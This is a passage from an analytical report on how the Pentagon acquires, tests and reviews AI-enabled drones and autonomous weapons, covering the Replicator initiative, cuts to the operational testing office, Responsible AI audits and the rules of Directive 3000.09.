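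*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many still in testing. People expected the Replicator initiative to settle questions about safety as well as speed by forcing decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons.

Hicks did not ask for a separate budget line, arguing that using the services' existing funds would deliver drones sooner and avoid "new bureaucracy". The Pentagon asked Congress to let it shift $300 million from other purposes in fiscal 2023, obtained another $200 million for fiscal 2024 and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Bill Greenwalt, who later argued for abolishing JCIDS, warned a House committee in October 2023 that the acquisition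 system could meet such a timetable only by working outside its normal budgeting rules.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the funding arrangement backfired. Because the money came through the services, the services could insist that the team use their existing contracts instead of faster ones. A committee of service officers, who may have lacked the technical expertise, chose the aircraft. One choice was the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that circles over an area until it strikes a target. Separate program offices then managed the aircraft and the munition.

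In May 2025 Beck told a House subcommittee that Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of systems that summer. By the August deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

Officials gave different accounts of the results of Replicator, an initiative meant to field thousands of systems. In DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), a defense official described the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to the services but gave no numbers. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, said thousands more drones were under contract and still coming off the assembly line when he left that summer. A DIU director called Replicator a "prototype effort," a modest description given its goal, and said the unit was now handing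 it to the services. That left the services to decide how many more systems to buy.

Members of Congress also struggled to learn what their money had bought. The Pentagon withheld many details on security grounds, and the Congressional Research Service still listed the lack of information as a problem in January 2026.

### Why Replicator fell short

The bureaucratic causes are the clearest, because people inside the program described them, and they are the ones officials could have avoided. A single office could have managed the Switchblade, and a separate budget would have weakened the services' control over contracts. Some observers wanted Congress to fund such a budget with money not tied to a single year, which would have given officials more room to experiment but weakened Congress's control over what they bought.

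Industry was another cause. Steckler partly blames the weak US manufacturing base, and quotes a drone maker who said building in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American weapons cannot use Chinese components. If thousands of drones were on order at the deadline, slow production probably caused some of the delay. But late contracts also delay deliveries, and the public evidence does not show how much of the shortfall each caused.

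There were also technical problems that better contracts would not have solved by the deadline. The Switchblade had performed poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for heavy electronic jamming. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether the chosen systems had the range for a Pacific war and could cope with the weather there. It also noted that swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

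The officials Steckler interviewed blamed Replicator's delay on funding, contracts and lack of expertise, not on concern that the drones were dangerous. Steckler adds that plentiful money can push the Pentagon toward immature technology or familiar, expensive systems, and thinks this plausibly contributed to the poor choice of aircraft. The delay did little to screen out flawed weapons, since Replicator still bought large numbers of one with a known weakness against jamming.

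### A portfolio manager and a new command

Replicator's second phase, announced in September 2024, covered defenses against small drones. In August 2025 Hegseth moved its resources to a new counter-drone organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first purchase in January 2026.

The Pentagon turned to competitions for attack drones. In the first phase of its Drone Dominance program, companies competed for a share of more than $1 billion in contracts and were scored on qualities such as ease of use and speed of production. Steckler reports that a Ukrainian company, SkyFall, and its British partner won with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry. The contest compared entries directly instead of relying on a committee's judgment, and the results showed how far American manufacturers had fallen behind.

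*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. This should prevent another split like the one over the Switchblade, but it also gives one office a great deal to do. Steckler warns that the Pentagon's new portfolio executives, who have similarly broad powers, must handle contracts, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share, after the department lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025.

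On September 30, 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy equipment and train people that normally belong to the services. Owen West, on leave as DIU's director, leads Project Agincourt, the team designing the command. In a November 30 memo, West and Max Strasiser, the team's chief operating officer, set October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They plan to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027.

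A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", but it is unclear how much buying power that would give the command. With its own money, the command could be the committed customer that most drone prototypes lack. It would not by itself produce more American batteries or make drones harder to jam.

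Like the Army's change to materiel release, the plan could weaken screening, because leaders told to spread drones quickly may be reluctant to reject one. Independent testers could offset this if they kept the power to delay a purchase.

### Moving the chief AI office

The Pentagon created a central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), partly to get AI out of the prototype stage. From 2021 the CDAO ranked alongside the department's research and engineering organization, but in August 2025 the Pentagon moved it into that organization.

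Plumb and Horowitz predicted that the Pentagon's demotion of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would slow the spread of AI. They thought the military would take it as a sign that AI was still a research project, and that new tools would have to go through the ordinary administrative and budget process that had held them back before. The worry makes sense because research organizations are good at paying for prototypes but have less influence over what the services buy. However, Plumb had led the CDAO, which gave her a personal reason to object. Pentagon officials replied that the move was a step toward "a uniform, AI-first push" and would add no review layers or bureaucratic processes.

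Military use of AI grew after the reorganization. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster, and US forces used the Maven targeting system heavily in the war with Iran. But these events are a poor test of the prediction, because Plumb and Horowitz were worried about newer pilots, while Maven had been in development since 2017 and was already past the prototype stage. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many newer pilots spread before and after the reorganization. War and pressure from the secretary could also have increased AI use despite a weaker central office.

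The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the new parent organization estimated it knew of only 70 to 80 percent of what the services were developing in AI and several other fields. The reorganization may not have caused this gap, but officials who do not know about a project cannot help it spread or ask whether anyone has checked it for faults.

### What the gap filters out

Small firms seem to be at less of a disadvantage than is usually assumed. The National Academies found that startups less than five years old won later Pentagon research funding at about the same rate as older firms. Experience with the Pentagon mattered more than age. Companies with one or two initial research awards were only modestly more likely than similar government contractors to win other defense work, but those with five or more were roughly 20 percentage points more likely. Repeated awards may teach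 a company how to find buyers and handle the paperwork, or better companies may win more awards. Most of these contracts are for research, so the findings do not show which companies reach large-scale production.

Stronger evidence about unfamiliar products comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which compares two kinds of Air Force research competition that ran side by side from 2017 to 2019. In the conventional kind, the Air Force named the product it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. In the open kind, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The researchers compared applicants ranked just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it, since the two groups should be much alike.

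Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a defense contract outside the small-business program by 11.4 percentage points. Winning a conventional award did not raise that chance, though it made further small research awards more likely. The benefit of open awards was not confined to young or small firms. Howell and colleagues think the open competitions worked partly because they showed the military useful technology it had not known about. That suggests the ordinary process loses some good products because nobody in the military thought to ask for them. The result for conventional awards also shows that a request from the research side does not guarantee a buyer later.

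Neither study measured how dangerous the products were, so neither can rule out that riskier products were more likely to be dropped. The few cases with enough detail suggest that funding matters more than risk. DIU took on one project, Real-Time Information and Effects, after confirming that its military partner had already budgeted for a follow-on contract. The product uses publicly available data to support troops, particularly in choosing targets. The company finished its prototype in 2023, and DIU reported a production agreement in November 2024. The underwater survey drone, a less worrying product, took about four years to reach the same stage. Hardware is slower to buy than software, and two projects cannot establish a pattern, but the link to targeting did not prevent Real-Time Information and Effects from getting a production agreement.

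The gap can hold back any system regardless of its risk, so it can also stop dangerous ones by accident. Anduril, which now makes autonomous weapons, got its first federal contract through an open Air Force award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Without the open competition, Anduril might have found it harder to enter the market, and the Air Force might have had fewer autonomous weapons to choose from, as well as fewer harmless products from other newcomers.

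Prototyping catches some systems that don't work. The Army tried to extend the range of its self-propelled howitzer but canceled the project in 2023 after prototype tests showed that the new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology. By contrast, a product dropped for lack of a budget line may have had nothing wrong with it.

Some faulty products also win production agreements. Microsoft adapted its augmented-reality headset to help soldiers see their surroundings and find targets, and the Army gave the company a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. Hardware and software problems then delayed the program. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition to design a replacement.

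## How weapons testing slows AI systems and what it catches

Testing is meant to catch faults in a product like the Army's headset before soldiers depend on it. Testers look for faults, which people who review budgets and contracts mostly don't, so the months testing takes are more likely than other acquisition delays to make a risky system safer. AI makes testers' job harder, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the staff who oversee testing.

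### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing comes first. Engineers from the manufacturer and the program office check whether a system meets its technical specification, usually under controlled conditions and while they can still change the design. For a drone that recognizes vehicles, they might measure how often the software labels a truck correctly from 2,000 meters on a clear day.

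In an operational test of the same drone, a platoon that had learned to fly it a few weeks earlier would use it in bad weather while others jammed the radio link and hid the trucks. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), treats operational testing as especially important because a weapon can meet its specification and still be little use in combat. Testers also run live-fire tests, shooting at a system to see whether it survives and firing weapons to see what damage they do.

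Each service has its own organization for operational tests, separate from the offices that buy equipment. Congress did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons, so in 1983 it created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees these tests and reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. In a letter to Hegseth published in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote that the Senate had voted 91 to 5 for the new office after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

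### Whether a bad report can stop a purchase

DOT&E approves the test plan of each program it oversees, confirms that the planned tests took place and evaluates the results, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. It does not run most trials itself. The law puts every program above a certain cost on DOT&E's oversight list, and the director or the secretary can add others. An inexpensive AI tool therefore gets this scrutiny only if one of them adds it.

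A major program cannot legally move beyond low-rate initial production (small early batches) until operational testing is complete and the defense committees in Congress have received DOT&E's report. The report does not have to be favorable. The director can hold up a program by refusing to approve a weak test plan, but after an adequate test, other officials decide whether to buy the system. The services can also send a system into combat before its testing ends.

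DOT&E found serious faults in two unmanned systems, but only one was cancelled. In May 2011 it reported that the Block 30 version of the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that mostly flies its route by itself, could not keep up the near-continuous watch the Air Force had planned because parts failed too often. A few weeks later the Pentagon certified to Congress that the program was essential and continued it. In August 2015 DOT&E reported on the Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned craft that towed a sonar just below the surface. The system failed on average after about 19 hours of operation, although the Navy required 75. Senators raised the finding, and the Navy ordered an independent review, then ended the program in 2016.

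The second report helped stop a purchase because people with power over the funding acted on it. DOT&E has no veto and must persuade such people, so its standing inside the Pentagon and its public reports matter more than they would if it could block purchases itself.

Both faults were also mechanical breakdowns, which testers can count and compare with a number in the requirement. Errors of judgment by targeting software are harder to grade unless the requirement sets a limit on them.

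### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a drone's software misidentifies a target in some unknown fraction *p* of attempts, and testers run *n* independent trials without seeing an error. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. (For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05.)

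| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 percent | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 300 days |

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. If one does, testers need roughly 470 trials instead of 299 to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

An error rate that sounds low may be too high for software in heavy use. Steckler reports 5,000 targets a day for Maven with Claude. At that volume, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 50 mistakes a day, and 0.1 percent would mean five. People may catch some of these mistakes before a strike, but they have less time to check each target as the number of targets rises.

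Testers can run three thousand trials in minutes on software that only reads images, once someone has correctly labeled the stored pictures they use. However, a thousand frames from one video of one truck provide little more evidence than a single trial, because the software will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Live trials take much longer and can be very expensive. An interceptor missile that hit its target in all 15 test shots could still have a failure rate of 18 percent, and no military is likely to fire 300 of them to measure the rate more precisely.

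### Changing conditions, enemies and software

The calculation holds only if the conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test. Testers can sample the weather and terrain they expect, but the system may be used in a war where both are different. Civilian driverless cars carry bulky sensors and large batteries, and they drive on roads their makers have already checked. Steckler notes that they still struggle in certain weather and that Waymo, one of the leading operators, relies on remote human staff to guide its cars through difficult situations. A small drone has less computing power and has to work where people are trying to destroy it.

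More random trials cannot show how often a system will fail against an enemy, because an enemy who finds a flaw that appears once in 3,000 random trials may be able to trigger it every time. The marines who evaded a sensor by hiding in a cardboard box, for example, did not need the sensor to fail often in general. Testers can look for such tricks by playing the enemy, which is called red-teaming, but their results depend on how inventive they are, and no formula like 3/*n* can estimate the risk from tricks they did not think of.

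If a company retrains its model, the 2,995 clean trials describe only the old version. Testers can quickly rerun the tests that use stored images, but they may have to repeat the live trials, including those that show how operators respond to the software's mistakes. At ten trials a day, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 percent takes ten months, and a company may replace its model several times in that period. The military then has to keep using old software, test each update less thoroughly or trust that the new version behaves like the old one.

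In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for traditional major programs and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapon systems, largely did not. Late testing may find the same faults as early testing, but they cost more to fix by then, so testing late adds delay without improving the screening. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

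### What the delays bought

RAND, a research organization that advises the US military, put testing at 15 percent of development costs for guided weapons and 21 percent for fixed-wing aircraft. These figures measure cost, not time, and come from hardware programs that predate current AI. They suggest that testing is a substantial part of developing a weapon but far from most of it. Two cases Steckler describes show how hard it is to separate time spent on testing from time spent making a system work.

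In 2011 the Navy received an urgent request for what became the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting support. It gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. For the next six years engineers kept developing it while testers assessed its safety and how well it worked in operations, and the Pentagon cleared it for use only in 2019. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months. In 2024, after limited fielding and several years of upgrades, the Navy decided to divest the aircraft and stop all testing.

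This was a poor result for an urgent request, and the assessments did not prevent the accidents. But engineers were still developing the aircraft throughout those six years, so testing cannot account for all of the delay. Earlier clearance would have given crews a less mature helicopter and possibly led to more accidents.

The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system, which shoots down ballistic missiles, took even longer. The Pentagon signed the contract in 1992 and began testing in 1995, but the tests failed for years. Lockheed, the manufacturer, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control caused the failures. The first system reached the field in 2008, 16 years after the contract, and US forces now rely on it in the Middle East.

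Testing delayed THAAD's deployment but kept faulty missiles out of the field. The tests exposed interceptors that missed, and the manufacturer had to improve them. THAAD also illustrates the problem with updates, since it failed further tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020, 12 years after it entered service.

Neither case justifies years of testing for every system. Steckler thinks an advanced fighter probably needs that much, while troops can test cheap, software-driven drones in the field and update them quickly, as Ukraine does. Field testing suits a drone that can fail without hurting anyone except its target, but it suits targeting software less well, because an error may be discovered only after the software has misidentified civilians.

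### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. He promised savings of more than $300 million a year. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best weapons. In a video reported by DefenseScoop, he said the aim was for troops to "get what they need faster."

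Steckler puts the cuts at nearly 74 percent of staff and 80 percent of the budget. Hegseth's memorandum gives neither percentage, and the size of the staff cut depends on which starting count is used. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the number filled. An earlier Military Times article, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), has lower figures and includes military staff.

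| What is counted | Before | Ordered level | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76 percent |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72 percent |
| Civilians in post, by the 2025 account | 82 | 30 | 63 percent |
| All staff, by the 2025 account | 94 | 45 | 52 percent |

The 74 percent figure is therefore plausible for civilian posts but too high for the office as a whole. Savings of $300 million would be 80 percent of the budget if the office had been spending about $375 million.

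Two former directors of Pentagon testing, quoted by Steckler, objected that the cuts risked leaving troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most." Former directors are obviously attached to the office, but their objection is stronger than the Pentagon's case in one respect. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganization by May 2026. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This could be sensible if the main danger is that troops wait too long for a weapon that works, but accepting more acquisition risk increases operational risk if the weapon doesn't work.

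### The testing office in 2026

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on June 30, found that civilian staffing had partly recovered, to 45 posts as of January. The cyber team has nearly regained its earlier size, but the land warfare team has 5 posts instead of 19. According to Military Times, the testing office also eliminated a directorate that covered emerging technologies, even though the department wants to be "AI-first."

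The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years of never dropping below 237. Some of the programs removed had finished testing, merged or ended, so the drop does not mean that 92 active programs lost their independent check. DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff have more to do, with nearly four listed programs for each authorized civilian post in January 2026, up from about two before the cuts.

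DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on too many programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap, which matters for drones because jamming is one of the main ways to defeat them. DOT&E also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, managed the data. The officers said these problems raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

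GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts. This is only slightly reassuring, because GAO finished its audit about a year after the order, and most large programs take many years to reach the field. Auditors also have difficulty finding a fault that nobody documented.

DOT&E has also lost some of its influence. The deputy directors who dealt with the services used to hold senior executive rank, roughly equivalent to a two-star general, but the reorganization gave their duties to lower-ranking staff. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security, but the reports were unclassified, and POGO (2026) found that they were still accessible on the site on August 17 to anyone who knew the addresses. POGO has since republished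 them and argues that removing the links appears to break federal law. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

Congress has tried to protect DOT&E. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties. Lawmakers also ordered a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. The office had not delivered it by May.

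Congress could also close a gap in the law, which does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Action officers worry that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. If they do, a new autonomous weapon could miss independent testing because of how the service bought it, however dangerous a failure would be.

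### AI projects outside the testing office

Many AI tools are too small to be put on the oversight list automatically, so their safety depends mostly on the organizations that build and use them. The Pentagon has guidance for these organizations under Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy while speeding up adoption. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026, examined how well the department was following this guidance.

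Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components about one case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five main services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies that work on intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. Their projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. The components answered between June and August 2025, and GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026. Ten cases cannot represent 378, and the officials who answered were describing their own projects, so they had some reason to make them look good.

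NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets, six principles set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. That is a serious gap because updates change the software, and monitoring it in use could catch faults that earlier tests could not.

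Six officials said they had identified risks in using their systems in operations. This may be a good sign, since people can only fix risks they have noticed. The four who had found none may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. But a Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, according to Bot Mutiny, and an Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data or algorithms. Testers can still measure how often such a model is wrong, but they will find it harder to work out why or to predict where it will fail next.

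The central office can offer little help. Seven of its ten Responsible AI posts are vacant, and it is unlikely to fill them while the Pentagon restructures it. Its coordinating council, which still has no charter, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were working on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration might have helped to solve. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

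The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, but had carried out neither by October 22. Even with full staffing, the office would not have a veto. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed the emphasis of Responsible AI, describing it as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment."

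How closely an AI system is screened depends heavily on its price and on how the military buys it. A large autonomous aircraft on the traditional path must still go through operational testing, and Congress must still receive a report before full production, although fewer experts are available to challenge the results. A targeting model added to existing software may face only the tests its own program chooses to run. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing for autonomous weapons, but decision-support software is not a weapon under that policy.

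## How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 applies regardless of how the military buys a weapon, so it covers autonomous weapons that DOT&E does not oversee. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was the first detailed public policy on such weapons from any country. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. Both aim to reduce "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to hit. Every weapon under the directive needs testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the project before formal development and again before fielding.

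### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target. Autonomous weapons choose their own. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable but does not have to approve it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen, though it may find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the chosen target. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can also be semi-autonomous if its crew fires it in a way that makes it likely to find only the chosen target.

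These definitions do not depend on whether a weapon uses AI. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that ordinary software is enough to make some weapons autonomous. A drone that relies heavily on machine learning is semi-autonomous if a person picks its targets. The directive therefore does not single out the weapons whose software is hardest to predict.

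A weapon's category also depends on how the military plans to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets on their own and could plausibly count as autonomous. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Altius is semi-autonomous when used this way, but it would become autonomous if a commander removed that step. The directive forbids commanders to do so without the approval required for an autonomous weapon.

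The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand and anything that is not a weapon system. It also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch notes that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively.

### The standard of human judgment

Weapons under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon has never specified what level is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

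The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. The phrase does not appear in the directive, but many people, including some senior officers, believe that it imposes such a ban or requirement.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version of the directive, illustrates the difference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) with an imaginary air-to-air missile. In his example, a commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile where communications do not work. The missile then uses image-recognition software to find and destroy a target, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts both people's decisions as human judgment, although they come before the missile finds anything. The missile might need senior review, depending on whether the operator had already chosen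 the aircraft it hits, but the directive would not forbid it. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a separate policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, keeps a human in the loop for decisions to use them.

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again after changes. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. These rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on every acquisition pathway.

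### Exemptions, approvals and waivers

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time to react or involve too many threats at once
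- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming

The exemptions for defensive weapons and jamming cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs senior review unless it gets a waiver.

The 2023 revision extended the exemptions to the defense of uncrewed vehicles, whereas the Department of Defense's 2012 text had exempted the defense of only crewed platforms and bases. The new exemption is also looser than the one for crewed ships, because it does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work."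 A robot dog carrying supplies could have a cannon for self-defense without senior approval, Kallenborn said, and could use it if it wandered near enemy tanks, which are equipment but usually have people inside.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's under secretary for policy, its under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials have to verify the following points.

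| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows an appropriate level | Demonstrations show that commanders and operators can exercise it and follow the law of war |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks | No separate criterion |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate criterion |
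| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behavior |
| Training | No separate criterion | Operators and commanders have training that explains what the weapon can and cannot do |
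| Controls | No separate criterion | Trained operators can understand them and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Planned use follows them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

Allen counted 11 criteria in the 2012 version, and the current version has 14. The additions include a check on risks to bystanders, which is relevant to targeting errors. But the criteria set no passing threshold, such as a maximum rate of mistaken attacks. The senior officials do not run tests themselves, so their screening is only as good as the evidence they get from testers, engineers and lawyers.

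Formal development starts at Milestone B for the largest programs and after a preliminary design review for others. Earlier research and prototyping need no senior approval. But using a prototype operationally counts as fielding, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon experimental.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. In 2022, Allen warned that repeating the review every time engineers retrained a model could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. The 2023 text doesn't require a review after every retraining, but officials must judge whether a change is large enough to need one.

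In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The separate testing rules still apply under a waiver. The 2012 version explicitly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, but another paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

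### A ship's gun, a scattered tank formation and targeting software

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode in which it chooses targets and fires by itself. That mode makes the Phalanx an autonomous weapon, but it needs no senior review because a sailor supervises it while it defends a crewed ship against incoming weapons. Horowitz reaches the same conclusion.

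The same gun on an uncrewed boat would have needed senior review under the 2012 rules, but the 2023 exemption now covers it. A version would still need review if it identified and shot people approaching a base, or if nobody could stop it during an attack.

Suppose an operator sees enemy tanks on surveillance video and sends a drone to attack them. The drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. Just Security describes a case in which the sighting was 20 minutes old and the tanks have scattered by the time the drone arrives. At 30 kilometers an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometers from where the operator saw it, and other tanks may have moved into the area.

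Whether the drone needs senior review depends on what its designers intend it to do next. If it attacks only tanks that it or another aircraft has tracked since the operator chose them, it is still semi-autonomous. If it searches the area and attacks any tank it recognizes, it is choosing targets by type, which a semi-autonomous weapon may not do. Under the directive's glossary, neither a general class of target nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific target group. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon used offensively, so this drone would need senior approval before development and again before fielding.

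A drone that looks for the original tanks but cannot reliably distinguish them from others is harder to classify. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should clarify such cases. The testing rules partly address them, since a weapon that cannot attack as its commander intended must stop or request input. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot request input, so it should stop. Developers can therefore avoid senior review by building a drone that stops its attack when the tanks scatter, but it would be less useful against an enemy who jams communications.

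Software that recommends targets to an officer needs no senior review. If it is a separate program, such as the Maven targeting system, it is probably not a weapon system and so falls outside the directive. If it is part of a weapon, the weapon can still count as semi-autonomous, because the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to point out possible targets to an operator. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, so the classification is the same whether the officer spends an hour or ten seconds on each target.

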